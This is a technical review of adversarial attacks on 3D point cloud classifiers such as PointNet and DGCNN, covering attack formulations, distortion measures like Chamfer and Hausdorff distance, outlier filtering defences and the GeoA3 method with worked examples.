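# Adversarial attacks on 3D point clouds: perturbation direction, imperceptibility, symmetry and sparsity

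## Point clouds, the networks that classify them, and how an attack is stated

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that trace the surface of an object or a scene. Self-driving cars and robots use point clouds to recognise what is around them, usually with a neural network. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberately chosen change to the points that makes the network assign the object to a wrong class, though a person may still recognise the object. Image classifiers were already known to be vulnerable to such attacks when Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, carried out what they believed was the first extensive study of attacks on networks that work directly on 3D points.

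### What the points are

A point cloud $P = \{p_1, \dots, p_n\}$ is a set of $n$ points, each with three coordinates. LiDAR scanners, which time the return of laser pulses, and depth cameras, which record a distance at every pixel, both produce point clouds. Software can also reconstruct one from a pair of ordinary photographs. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes point clouds as the raw output of most devices that capture 3D data.

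In most attack experiments, though, software samples the points from a computer-aided design (CAD) model, with no sensor involved. In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) spread 1,024 points over the faces of each model in proportion to their area and scaled the result to fit a unit sphere. Later experiments mostly follow this procedure. Every coordinate then lies between −1 and 1, so a displacement of 0.05 is a fortieth of the widest possible span. Real scans are less uniform in density, and in *PointNet++*, Qi, Yi and colleagues (2017) name perspective, distance from the sensor and motion as causes. Real scans are also incomplete, because a scanner gets no returns from the far side of an object.

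An attack on an image can slightly change the brightness of pixels without moving them. A bare point cloud has only coordinates, so a 3D attack has to modify the shape itself, and large movements are noticeable (*Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model*, 2025). Some clouds also carry colour, but the usual classification experiments use coordinates alone.

### PointNet and its critical points

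The $n$ points can be listed in $n!$ orders, all describing the same object, so a classifier should give the same answer for every order. This is hard for an ordinary network. When Qi and colleagues fed the coordinates to one as a single long list, it correctly classified 24.2% of the test objects in a 40-class benchmark, and 45.0% after they sorted the list.

PointNet gets round the problem in three steps. First, one function $h$, a small network with the same weights for every point, turns each point's coordinates into a vector of $K$ features ($K$ is 1,024 in the standard version). Then max pooling takes, for each feature separately, the largest value that any point has produced. Finally a few ordinary layers, written $\gamma$, turn the $K$ maxima into a score for each class:

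$$F(P) = \gamma\big(u\big), \qquad u_k = \max_{i=1,\dots,n} h_k(p_i).$$

The order of the arguments does not affect their maximum, so it does not affect the output. In the same comparison, this design reached 87.1%, while using an average instead of the maximum gave 83.8%.

With max pooling, some points can have no effect on the network's output, which matters a great deal for attacks. For example, if three points have feature vectors (5, 1), (2, 7) and (3, 3), the pooled vector is (5, 7), and the third point contributes nothing to it. Deleting that point or moving it slightly leaves the output unchanged. But if it moves far enough that its features become (6, 3), it replaces the first point as the source of the first maximum.

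Qi and colleagues call the points that supply the maxima the critical point set. They prove that this set has at most $K$ members, and show that any cloud which contains it and stays inside a larger "upper-bound shape" has the same pooled feature. The limit of $K$ does not guarantee a sparse set at the usual sizes, since with 1,024 features and 1,024 points every point could be critical. The evidence that a sparse subset suffices is experimental. In their pictures the critical points form something like the object's skeleton, and removing half the points lowered accuracy by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose which points to keep. These results show robustness to accidental damage, but an attacker with access to the network can compute which points are critical and target them.

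The theorem covers only the pooling network. The full PointNet (89.2% on the same benchmark) begins with a small alignment network that predicts a matrix to bring the object into a standard pose. That network has its own max pooling, so a point can matter there and nowhere else. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, also object to reading a point's importance off the pooling layer, because several layers follow it and a point may supply a maximum that those layers hardly use. The objection seems right, since critical points determine the pooled feature, but showing that any particular one determines the class takes a further step.

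### Networks that use neighbourhoods

PointNet processes each point separately until the pooling step, so it has no direct measure of local shape. Its successors add one but keep the overall design. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) describes that design as a stack of layers that produce features for each point, a symmetric operation that merges the features regardless of their order, and a fully connected part that outputs the class.

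PointNet++ picks centres one at a time, each as far as possible from those already chosen, and runs a small PointNet on the points within a fixed radius of each centre. It then treats the centres as a smaller cloud and repeats the procedure to compute features of larger and larger regions.

DGCNN (Wang et al.) links each point to its nearest neighbours. It computes a feature for each link from the point's position and the offset to the neighbour, then takes the maximum over the links. After each layer it recomputes the neighbours by feature similarity, so points on the two wings of an aeroplane can become neighbours even though they are far apart.

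*Point Transformer* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) computes a weighted sum over each point's 16 nearest neighbours, with weights computed from the features and relative positions. Its last pooling is an average, so PointNet's notion of a critical point does not directly apply.

*Mamba3D* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the cloud into patches of nearest neighbours and lets adjacent patches exchange features. It then processes the patches as a sequence with a state space model, a kind of recurrent network whose computation grows only linearly with input length.

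In all four networks, moving a point also changes the features of points that have not moved, which cannot happen in the per-point stage of PointNet.

### The datasets

*3D ShapeNets* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2014) introduced ModelNet, a large collection of CAD models. Its 40-class version, ModelNet40, has 12,311 models of mostly man-made objects, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Princeton University, which distributes the set, cleaned the models in-house. Point clouds sampled from them are complete and free of clutter, unlike those a scanner produces.

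Uy, Pham and colleagues thought that accuracies of about 92% on such data were too optimistic, so they built ScanObjectNN from scans of real rooms (*Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, 2019). It has 2,902 objects in 15 categories, according to *Let Images Give You More* (2022), many of them partly hidden or mixed with background. The hardest variant, with 11,416 training and 2,882 test samples, also shifts, rotates and rescales the box that cuts each object out of its scene. *Adaptive Channel Encoding for Point Cloud Analysis* (2021) reports accuracies on that variant of 68.2% for PointNet, 77.9% for PointNet++ and 78.1% for DGCNN.

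These figures affect how to interpret an attack success rate. If a classifier already gets three objects in ten wrong, an attack that changed nothing would still be counted as successful on those three. Tan and Kotthaus avoid this by drawing 25 test objects per class and keeping only those that the network classifies correctly before the attack.

ShapeNet Part is for a different task, segmentation, in which the network labels every point with the part it belongs to, such as a chair leg or a cup handle. It comes from *A Scalable Active Framework for Region Annotation in 3D Shape Collections*, in which Yi, Kim and colleagues (2016) produced per-point labels for 31,963 models in 16 categories. Their benchmark release includes only segmentations that experts had verified. The PointNet experiments used a version with 16,881 shapes and 50 kinds of part.

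### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let the attacker add a displacement $\delta_i$ to each point $p_i$, and write $\Delta$ for all the displacements together. In the formulation that Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, use, which goes back in substance to Xiang and colleagues, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\; L(F, P+\Delta, y) + \lambda\, D(P, P+\Delta),$$

where $y$ is the true class, $L$ the attack loss, $D$ a measure of distortion and $\lambda$ a weight that sets the price of distortion. A common choice of $L$ is the negative cross-entropy, which is simply the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. It stands at −0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and at −2.30 when it is 0.1, so a lower value means a stronger attack. The procedure resembles the training of a network with the roles exchanged: the weights stay fixed and the gradient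 moves the points.

The outcome depends heavily on $\lambda$. If the weight is too high, the cloud barely changes and keeps its class, while too low a weight lets the points move too far. Tang and colleagues therefore repeat the optimisation in ten rounds of binary search, with 500 gradient steps. The alternative is to replace the penalty with a hard limit. In projected gradient descent (PGD), which Sun and colleagues use, each step moves the points to worsen the classification, then a projection returns any that have left the permitted region, for instance a range of 0.05 around each original coordinate. The penalty is useful for finding how small a change suffices, and the hard limit for comparing several networks under the same constraint.

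So far the attack is untargeted, since any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack the attacker names the class $t$ that the network should output. Xiang and colleagues use the loss

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \max_{j \neq t} Z_j - Z_t\big),$$

where $Z_j$ is the network's raw score for class $j$. This loss reaches zero as soon as class $t$ has the highest score, and from then on the optimiser spends its effort on reducing distortion alone. They note that untargeted attacks are easier, so equal success rates in the two settings are not equal achievements.

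An attacker can also add or delete points. Adding $k$ points has no counterpart in an image of fixed size, and the search space is huge because a new point can go anywhere. Deleting points imitates occlusion in a scan, but Xiang and colleagues excluded it from their experiments so that the points would still cover the object. Most of the research on perturbation direction, symmetry and sparsity concerns attacks that move points without changing their number.

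The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the changes the attacker may make. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can compute exact gradients, which the procedures above require. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the network and observe its outputs or compute the attack on a substitute network, from which it may not transfer. Sun and colleagues also distinguish white-box attackers by whether they take account of the defence placed in front of the classifier. Nearly all these settings assume that the attacker can edit the coordinates directly in a file, which is a generous assumption when the data come from a sensor.

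### Measuring the distortion

The simplest choice for $D$ is the $l_2$ norm of the perturbation,

$$\|\Delta\|_2 = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\delta_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

It needs to know which new point belongs to which old one, and so it works only when points move. The other two common measures compare the clouds as sets and also cover addition and deletion. With $P'$ for the altered cloud, the Chamfer distance in its squared form is

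$$\mathrm{CD}(P,P') = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\min_{q \in P'}\|p-q\|^2 + \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{q \in P'}\min_{p \in P}\|q-p\|^2,$$

and the Hausdorff distance is

$$\mathrm{HD}(P,P') = \max\Big\{\max_{p \in P}\min_{q \in P'}\|p-q\|,\; \max_{q \in P'}\min_{p \in P}\|q-p\|\Big\}.$$

If four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an attack moves the last to 3.4, the other three still match exactly. The points at 3 and 3.4 are each other's nearest neighbours across the two clouds, at a squared distance of 0.16. Each half of the Chamfer distance (CD) is therefore 0.16/4 = 0.04, and the CD is 0.08. The Hausdorff distance (HD) is 0.4, or 0.16 if squared, and the $l_2$ norm of the perturbation is 0.4.

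Papers define the two set distances differently. Xiang and colleagues square them and measure only from the new cloud to the old, because they introduce them for attacks that add points and leave the original ones alone. Tan and Kotthaus measure in both directions without squaring. The same toy perturbation has a CD of 0.04 under the first convention and 0.2 under the second. When an attack moves points, the one-way distances can be zero even though the shape has changed. For example, if the point at 3 moves onto the one at 2, every new point coincides with an old one, so both one-way distances are zero although the end of the line is gone. How well any of these distances matches what a person notices is a separate question.

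### Normals and curvature

The $l_2$ norm is the same for a move along the surface and an equally long move away from it. Some attacks need to distinguish the two because they try to avoid outliers, stray points that *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) calls noticeable and easy to remove. These attacks use the normal at each point, which is the direction perpendicular to the surface. In a CAD model, the normal comes from the face on which the point lies, but a scan contains only points, so software has to estimate the surface from them.

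The usual method takes the $k$ nearest neighbours of $p_i$, computes their mean $\bar q$ and forms the 3×3 covariance matrix

$$C_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q}(q-\bar q)(q-\bar q)^\top.$$

On a smooth surface, the neighbours spread widely in two directions and hardly at all in the third. The eigenvector of $C_i$ with the smallest eigenvalue points in that third direction and is the estimated normal $n_i$. The other two eigenvectors span the tangent plane. Any displacement $\delta_i$ is the sum of a normal part, $(\delta_i \cdot n_i)\,n_i$, and a tangent part. The method does not determine which of the two opposite normals points outwards, so an attack that distinguishes inside from outside needs a separate step to choose between them.

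The same eigenvalues $e_1 \le e_2 \le e_3$ give a measure of curvature, $e_1/(e_1+e_2+e_3)$, which is zero on a flat patch and grows as the neighbours leave the plane. Another measure averages, over the neighbours $q$, the absolute inner product between $n_i$ and the unit vector from $p_i$ to $q$. On a sphere of radius $R$, a neighbour at distance $d$ contributes $d/2R$. This grows with the sphere's curvature but also with the distance between points, so values from clouds of different density are not directly comparable.

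Both estimates depend on $k$. A small neighbourhood makes them sensitive to noise, and a large one rounds off edges. Both are less accurate on thin parts. With 1,024 points for a whole object, the two faces of a tabletop or a wing can lie closer together than adjacent points on either face, and the neighbourhood then mixes points from both.

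## The first attacks and the stray points they left

Most attacks of 2018 and 2019 applied methods that had worked on images to point coordinates, without using normals or curvature. One family is based on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction makes the classification worse. Iterative attacks such as PGD repeat this step. The other family follows the Carlini-Wagner attack, which penalises distortion to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

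### One gradient step

Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, describe three ways to scale the step. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the coordinates of $p_i$, let $G$ be the gradients of all the points together, and let $\varepsilon$ be the step size. The sign step, the per-point step and the whole-cloud step are then

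$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i), \qquad \delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}, \qquad \delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\|G\|}.$$

The sign step moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$, so each point can move only along a few diagonals. The per-point step moves each point by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient. The whole-cloud step fixes only the length of the entire perturbation, so points with larger gradients move farther.

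Suppose a point at (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) on a horizontal tabletop has gradient (0.02, −0.01, −0.02), of length 0.03, and that $\|G\| = 0.5$.

| Step | $\varepsilon$ | Displacement | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.05 | (−0.050, 0.050, 0.050) | 0.087 |
| Per-point | 0.05 | (−0.033, 0.017, 0.033) | 0.050 |
| Whole-cloud | 1 | (−0.040, 0.020, 0.040) | 0.060 |

All three steps move the point off the tabletop. Under the whole-cloud step, a point whose gradient is five times as long would move 0.3, nearly a third of the radius of the sphere that contains the object.

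To a first approximation, the attack loss changes by the sum of $g_i \cdot \delta_i$, which is $-\varepsilon\|G\| = -0.5$ for the whole-cloud step. If the true class started with a probability of 0.9, the loss would fall from −0.11 to −0.61 and the probability to about 0.55. This estimate is unreliable over such a long step, so the iterative attacks recompute the gradient at each iteration. Liu and colleagues used ten iterations.

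Many points do not move, because in PointNet a point that supplies no maximum to a pooling layer has a gradient of zero. Liu and colleagues report an average $l_2$ norm of 1.2 for a single per-point step with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, which corresponds to roughly 580 moved points out of 1,024.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, iterated the whole-cloud step and found that it attacked better and converged more steadily than the sign step. They stopped at a fixed average distance between the altered points and the original cloud. PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 89.2% to 59.2% at an average distance of 0.02, to 9.25% at 0.05 and to zero at 0.06. Gradient steps are still used, and *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) refines them with gradient weights, adaptive step sizes and random subsets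 of the cloud.

### Searching for the smallest change

Xiang and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner approach, with the targeted loss and the $l_2$ penalty described earlier. They ran ten rounds of binary search on the weight $\lambda$, raising it after a success and lowering it after a failure, and kept the smallest successful perturbation.

They attacked a PointNet trained on ModelNet40. They took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes and tried to make the model classify each object as each of the nine other classes. All 2,250 attacks succeeded. The mean $l_2$ norm of the perturbations was 0.3032 overall, 0.0874 for the easiest pair of classes and 0.4674 for the hardest.

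A norm of 0.3032 over 1,024 points implies an average displacement below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues needed 0.06 to defeat the same type of network completely, even though any wrong class counted as a success. The comparison is rough because the test objects differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that searching for a small perturbation was worthwhile.

Xiang and colleagues also added points without moving the original ones. They started the new points on top of critical points and let the optimiser shift them. They then discarded any that hardly moved, since these did not change the shape. This attack also succeeded every time. With the Hausdorff distance as the penalty, it added 88 points on average, the farthest of them 0.18 from the object. With the Chamfer distance, it added 51, but the farthest was 0.42 away. They concluded that the Hausdorff penalty gives less noticeable results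 even though it adds more points.

They then tried adding points in compact groups that would look like separate objects near the original. To choose starting positions, they took eight objects of the target class, extracted the 32 most important critical points from each, clustered them, and used the largest clusters. In one version, the optimiser shaped 32 points into a small ball near the surface, and in the other it slightly deformed an aeroplane made of 64 points and shrunk to three tenths of its size.

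| Shapes added | Balls, all pairs | Balls, hardest pair | Aeroplanes, all pairs | Aeroplanes, hardest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 4% | 54.6% | 8% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 64% | 93.8% | 20% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 80% | 97.3% | 56% |

According to the paper's abstract, all targeted attacks had a success rate above 99%, but the paper's own results fall short of that for the aeroplanes and for fewer than three balls. A single ball was hardly compact, as its two farthest points were 0.54 apart on average, compared with 0.18 when three balls were used. These additions are easy to see, so the attack relies on viewers finding them unremarkable.

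### Holding the points near the surface

Liu and colleagues recognised that stray points gave their attacks away, and proposed two remedies. The simpler one, which they call clipping, ties the length of each displacement to the average distance $\bar d$ between a point and its nearest neighbour in the clean cloud:

$$\delta_i' = \bar d\,\frac{\delta_i}{\|\delta_i\|}.$$

As printed, the formula gives every moved point a displacement of exactly $\bar d$, so it would also lengthen any displacement shorter than that. If $\bar d$ is 0.04, the whole-cloud step in the example shrinks from 0.06 to 0.04, but the point still rises 0.027 above the tabletop.

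The stricter remedy returns each point to the triangle of the CAD model from which the software had sampled it. With $n$ as the unit normal of the triangle, $t$ as one of its corners and $p'$ as the moved point, the new position is

$$p'' = p' - n\,\big(n \cdot (p' - t)\big).$$

In the example, this removes the vertical 0.04 and keeps the sideways movement of (−0.04, 0.02, 0). If the point has left its triangle, the attack moves it to the nearest edge. The shape stays the same and only the density of the points changes. But the attacker needs the original triangles, which a scan does not provide.

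Liu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on correctly classified objects. They repeated the tests on 16 distinct classes because some ModelNet40 classes, such as chair and stool, are hard even for people to tell apart.

| Attack | PointNet, 40 classes | PointNet++, 40 classes | PointNet, 16 classes | PointNet, 16 classes, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole-cloud step | 58.8% | 36.5% | 39.8% | 4.6% |
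| Iterative whole-cloud | 90.1% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 16.2% |
| The same, clipped | 77.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 10.9% |
| The same, projected | 26.0% | 24.5% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| Iterative per-point | 88.1% | 96.6% | 64.5% | 19.7% |

Clipping reduced the attack's success rate on 40 classes relatively little, while projection removed most of its success. The projected attack almost never worked on the 16 distinct classes, so many of its successes on the full set were probably confusions between similar objects. With larger steps, its success rate on 40 classes levelled off at about 30% to 40%. These results suggest that the early attacks worked mostly by moving points off the surface, though they cover only this simple way of keeping points on it.

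They also tried three defences. Adversarial training, which adds attacked clouds to the training data, halved the success rate of the iterative whole-cloud attack but only reduced that of the per-point attack from 64.5% to 59.1%. The training used one-step whole-cloud attacks, and the protection did not extend well to attacks that distribute the movement differently. Deleting the 100 points with the largest gradients worked better, reducing the success rates to 19.9% for the whole-cloud attack and 32.2% for the per-point attack. Removing outliers was the most effective defence overall, but it led to 2.6% of the clean objects being misclassified.

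Outlier removal also worked against the per-point attack, even though Liu and colleagues say this attack generates no outliers. They attribute the filter's success to max pooling. Points that supply no maximum have no gradient, so the attack doesn't move them. Once the filter deletes some of the moved points, these unmoved points supply maxima and the network recovers the shape.

They concluded from such results that point cloud networks are easier to defend than image networks. Sun and colleagues later undermined that conclusion by tailoring an attack to a defence based on outlier removal, which reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.0%.

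In *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) acknowledged that their earlier attacks and those of Xiang and colleagues had produced outlying points. They generalised the projection, which had placed points exactly on the surface, to allow points within a chosen distance of it. They also began deforming connected regions so that no point would be isolated.

### Where the outliers come from

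The gradient $g_i$ gives the direction in which moving $p_i$ reduces the attack loss fastest. It contains no information about where the surface lies, so the step can move the point off the surface. The distortion penalty has to prevent this, and the usual penalties do so poorly.

Moving a single point in a cloud of 1,024 points by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an $l_2$ norm of 0.3, and so does moving every point by 0.0094. If each moved point's nearest neighbour in the original cloud is still its own old position, the squared Chamfer distance from the new cloud to the old is also the same, at 0.000088. The Hausdorff distance is 0.3 for the first perturbation and 0.0094 for the second. A penalty on the $l_2$ norm or on this Chamfer distance therefore does not favour the even perturbation, although a viewer might never notice it.

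What it does prefer follows from the gradients. At a minimum of $L + \lambda\|\Delta\|_2$ the gradient of the loss and that of the penalty cancel, so

$$g_i + \lambda\,\frac{\delta_i}{\|\Delta\|_2} = 0, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \delta_i = -\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\lambda}\,g_i.$$

Each displacement is proportional to the gradient at that point, as in the whole-cloud step. Max pooling concentrates the gradient on the points that supply the maxima, and some of these matter far more than others, so the perturbation is equally uneven.

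The displacements that Xiang and colleagues measured fit this account. About 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, so together they contributed at most 0.02 to the sum of squared displacements. A norm of 0.3032 requires a sum of 0.09, so at least three quarters of it came from the other 20% of points. Most of those moved by less than 0.03, so only a small minority of points moved farther.

*Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* provides more direct evidence. Its attack combines a Chamfer penalty, a Hausdorff penalty and a curvature term, and it succeeds 83.5% of the time after a filter removes the 1% of points that look most like outliers. The success rate falls to 82.2% without the Chamfer penalty and to 24.5% without the Hausdorff penalty. The paper also describes the constraint used by Xiang and colleagues as a limit on each point, which would have ruled out large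 moves, but their formula sums over the whole cloud.

### Why a few stray points matter

Slight noise in an image disappears among the picture's patterns. A bare point cloud has no texture or shading, so viewers infer its shape mainly from depth and outline, and a single point off the surface looks like a spike. Xiang and colleagues had called their altered clouds nearly indistinguishable from the originals, based on their own pictures. In the geometry-aware paper's study, 128 people saw the original beside two attacked versions and chose the one that resembled it more. In 82.06% of 1,500 trials, they chose the version made with surface penalties over that of Xiang and colleagues. The comparison shows which attack was less visible, but not whether either would go unnoticed.

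Stray points are also easy for software to find. A standard filter computes each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and deletes points where that distance is unusually large. In the geometry-aware paper's tests, deleting 1% of the points this way, about ten per object, reduced the targeted success rate against PointNet from 100% to 1.42% for the attack of Xiang and colleagues and to 0.63% for that of Liu and colleagues.

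Closeness to the decision boundary explains little of the attacks' collapse when points are removed. The loss of Xiang and colleagues stops raising the target class's score once that class leads, so their clouds may lie close enough to the boundary for any disturbance to undo the attack. The same paper tested this with a loss that keeps increasing the target's probability, and only 3.21% of the attacks survived the removal of 1% of the points.

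Random deletion works less well than the filter but still undoes many attacks. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested both on clouds that Xiang and colleagues' method had attacked by shifting points. PointNet's accuracy on these clouds was 0.7%. Deleting 500 points at random raised it to 64.7%, and the filter alone raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on unfiltered clean clouds was 88.3%.

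## What imperceptible means and how it is measured

Papers on point cloud attacks use four different criteria for calling a perturbation imperceptible: the change is small, the surface keeps its shape, a person does not notice the change, or a filter does not detect it. A point far from the surface meets none of them, which is probably why papers switch between them so easily.

Other perturbations satisfy some of the four claims but not others. If the points in the middle of a tabletop slide 0.2 along it, the change is large but the table keeps its shape. If the tabletop bulges smoothly by the same amount, the shape changes, but no point is far enough from its neighbours for a filter to find, and someone who has never seen the original may not notice anything wrong. A small change can also be easy to undo. *EIDOS* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares its attack, Eidos, with SI-Adv,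 a 2022 attack that moves points along the surface. Against a PointNet protected by DUP-Net, Eidos left smaller distortions but succeeded only 76.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for SI-Adv.

Attacks also differ in what they try to preserve. According to *PWAVEP* (2026), a paper on defences, SI-Adv defines imperceptibility as an unchanged shape, while another attack, HiT-ADV, hides deformations where the surface is already complex. Only a claim about what a person would notice concerns perception in the ordinary sense. Most papers substitute other measures because software can check them easily.

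### Hard cases for the distances

The $l_2$ norm, the Chamfer distance (CD) and the Hausdorff distance (HD) all measure the size of a change, but they give different results even for very simple changes.

If one point among 1,024 moves 0.4 away from the surface, the squared CD is at most 2 × 0.16/1,024, or about 0.0003, and half that if other points lie close to its original position. The same move gave a squared CD of 0.08 in the cloud of four points. The HD is 0.4 in both clouds.

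The HD does register the spike, but it depends only on the farthest point, so it is the same whether one point has moved 0.4 or a hundred have. The one-way HD also depends on the direction of measurement. It is 0.4 from the new cloud to the old, but from the old cloud to the new it is the width of the gap that the moved point left behind, perhaps 0.04.

If two points that lie a distance of 1 apart swap places, the set of points doesn't change, so the Chamfer distance (CD) and Hausdorff distance (HD) are zero and a network that ignores order gives the same output. But the $l_2$ norm of the perturbation is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, because each point has moved a distance of 1.

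Mismatched point order may also have inflated at least one published $l_2$ norm. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report an average $l_2$ norm of 19.5 for GeoA³, the attack from *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, against DGCNN. That would mean a typical displacement of 0.6, more than half the radius of the sphere that holds the object, although the squared HD is only 0.0046. Tang and colleagues report an $l_2$ norm of 1.589 for the same attack and type of network. One possible explanation for the larger figure is that the software compared the points out of order, which would increase the $l_2$ norm without changing the set distances.

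### Earth mover's distance, curvature and regularity

The earth mover's distance (EMD) does not depend on the listed order, because it finds its own pairing. It assigns every old point to exactly one new point so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(P,P') = \min_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|p_i - p'_{\phi(i)}\|,$$

where $\phi$ ranges over all one-to-one assignments. After the exchange of two points, the EMD is zero. It also registers changes in density. If 100 points leave one wing of an aeroplane and settle among the points of the other, the CD and HD stay small as long as enough points remain to cover both wings. The EMD includes the whole journey, because each point can be a partner only once. But it is still an average, and a single spike of 0.4 adds only 0.0004 to it.

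Curvature measures compare local shape, but papers define curvature differently. GeoA³ uses the average inner product between a point's normal and the directions to its neighbours. *Curvature-Invariant Adversarial Attacks for 3D Point Clouds* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this average ignores direction, although distortions in some directions are easier to see than in others. It instead reports the change in Gaussian curvature, which is the product of the largest and smallest bending at a point. This measure comes from *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022), which aims to keep the lengths of curves on the surface nearly constant. Rolling a flat sheet into a tube, for example, increases the GeoA³ measure but leaves Gaussian curvature at zero.

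Geometric regularity, which the GeoA³ paper introduced, describes the roughest place in the new cloud:

$$R(P') = \max_{p \in P'}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \|q - \mathrm{proj}_{T(p)}\,q\|.$$

Here $N(p)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $p$, and $\mathrm{proj}_{T(p)}\,q$ is the projection of $q$ onto the tangent plane that the software fits to those neighbours. A lower value means a smoother cloud. The formula does not compare the attacked cloud with the original, so a clean table with sharp corners already has a positive value, and an attack that rounded the corners could lower it.

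These measures can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. Tang and colleagues varied the number of points their sparse attack on PointNet could move. Going from 2 points to about 30 lowered the HD from 0.0606 to 0.0032 and the geometric regularity from 0.270 to 0.160, but raised the EMD from 0.0006 to 0.0020 and the change in curvature from 0.0004 to 0.0015. The version with about 30 points is therefore much less perceptible by HD but more perceptible by EMD.

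### Squared and unsquared distances

Squaring the distances in the CD and HD makes an improvement look larger. If one attack has an unsquared HD of 0.3 and another 0.1, the ratio between them is 3, but squaring raises it to 9. Zhang, Gu and colleagues report a 7.2% improvement in HD but give no formula for it. If they squared the distances, the distance itself typically fell by only about 3.7%.

Squaring can also reverse a ranking, because papers average over many objects. Suppose one attack has an HD of 0.10 on each of two objects, while another has 0.02 on one and 0.16 on the other. The second attack looks better when the unsquared distances are averaged (0.09 against 0.10) but worse when the squared distances are averaged (0.013 against 0.010). For the same reason, taking the square root of a published average of squared distances does not generally give the average unsquared distance.

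Readers often cannot tell which convention a paper uses. Tang and colleagues also give no formula for the HD. Their value of 0.0606 for two moved points could mean that the farther one lies 0.06 from the original cloud, where it might pass for noise. If the value is squared, that point lies about 0.25 away and forms a conspicuous spike.

Three papers report the HD of GeoA³ and SI-Adv against PointNet on ModelNet40, all with 1,024 points per object.

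| Source | GeoA³, HD (10⁻²) | SI-Adv, HD (10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | 0.73 | 4.25 |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.524 | 2.259 |
| Zhang, Gu and colleagues | 3.47 | 3.45 |

The first two papers give GeoA³ a clear advantage and the last finds no difference. Squaring the HD does not explain this disagreement on its own. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues square it, so their 0.0073 is about 0.085 unsquared, while the 0.0347 of Zhang, Gu and colleagues is either 0.035 or 0.19, depending on whether they squared it too. The set-ups also differ, since Zhang, Gu and colleagues scaled the objects to a unit cube instead of a unit ball and limited every attack to 0.16 per coordinate. Values from different papers are therefore not comparable, and even a ranking from one paper may not hold in another.

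### GeoA³

In GeoA³, Wen and colleagues combine three penalties to offset the weaknesses of each. The attack minimises

$$L + \beta\,\big(\mathrm{CD} + 0.1\,\mathrm{HD} + C\big), \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p' \in P'}\big(\kappa'(p') - \kappa(p)\big)^2,$$

where $L$ is the targeted attack loss and binary search sets the weight $\beta$. The CD is squared and two-way. The HD is squared and runs only from the new cloud to the old, the direction that finds spikes. In the curvature term $C$, $p$ is the old point nearest to $p'$, and $\kappa$ is the average inner product with the normal over 16 neighbours. To save time, the attack computes the normals once, on the clean cloud, and uses them for both values.

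A flat tabletop shows how the penalties differ. Let a single point rise straight up, treat its 16 neighbours as 0.04 away, and assume that no other point moves. The weighted penalties, in units of 10⁻⁴, are approximately:

| Height of the point | CD | 0.1 HD | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 160 | 10 |

For a small bump, the curvature penalty is the largest, but it levels off as the bump grows because an inner product of unit vectors cannot exceed 1. For a tall spike, the HD penalty is by far the largest. If a whole patch of the tabletop rises together, the curvature changes only around the patch's rim, so GeoA³ can deform a region smoothly with little curvature penalty.

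Experiments by Wen and colleagues fit this account. They attacked 25 correctly classified objects from each of ten ModelNet40 classes, removed one penalty at a time, and measured how many attacks still fooled PointNet after an outlier filter deleted some of the points.

| Version | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three penalties | 83.47% | 52.61% | 31.58% | 11.71% | 0.0968 |
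| Without CD | 82.17% | 50.08% | 30.24% | 10.01% | 0.1020 |
| Without HD | 24.51% | 11.68% | 6.60% | 3.12% | 0.1588 |
| Without curvature | 53.85% | 14.88% | 5.57% | 2.00% | 0.1055 |

When the filter deletes few points, it removes the tallest spikes, and the HD penalty matters most. When it deletes 10% of points or more, the curvature penalty matters slightly more. The CD penalty contributes little at any deletion rate, although papers report the CD more often than regularity or curvature.

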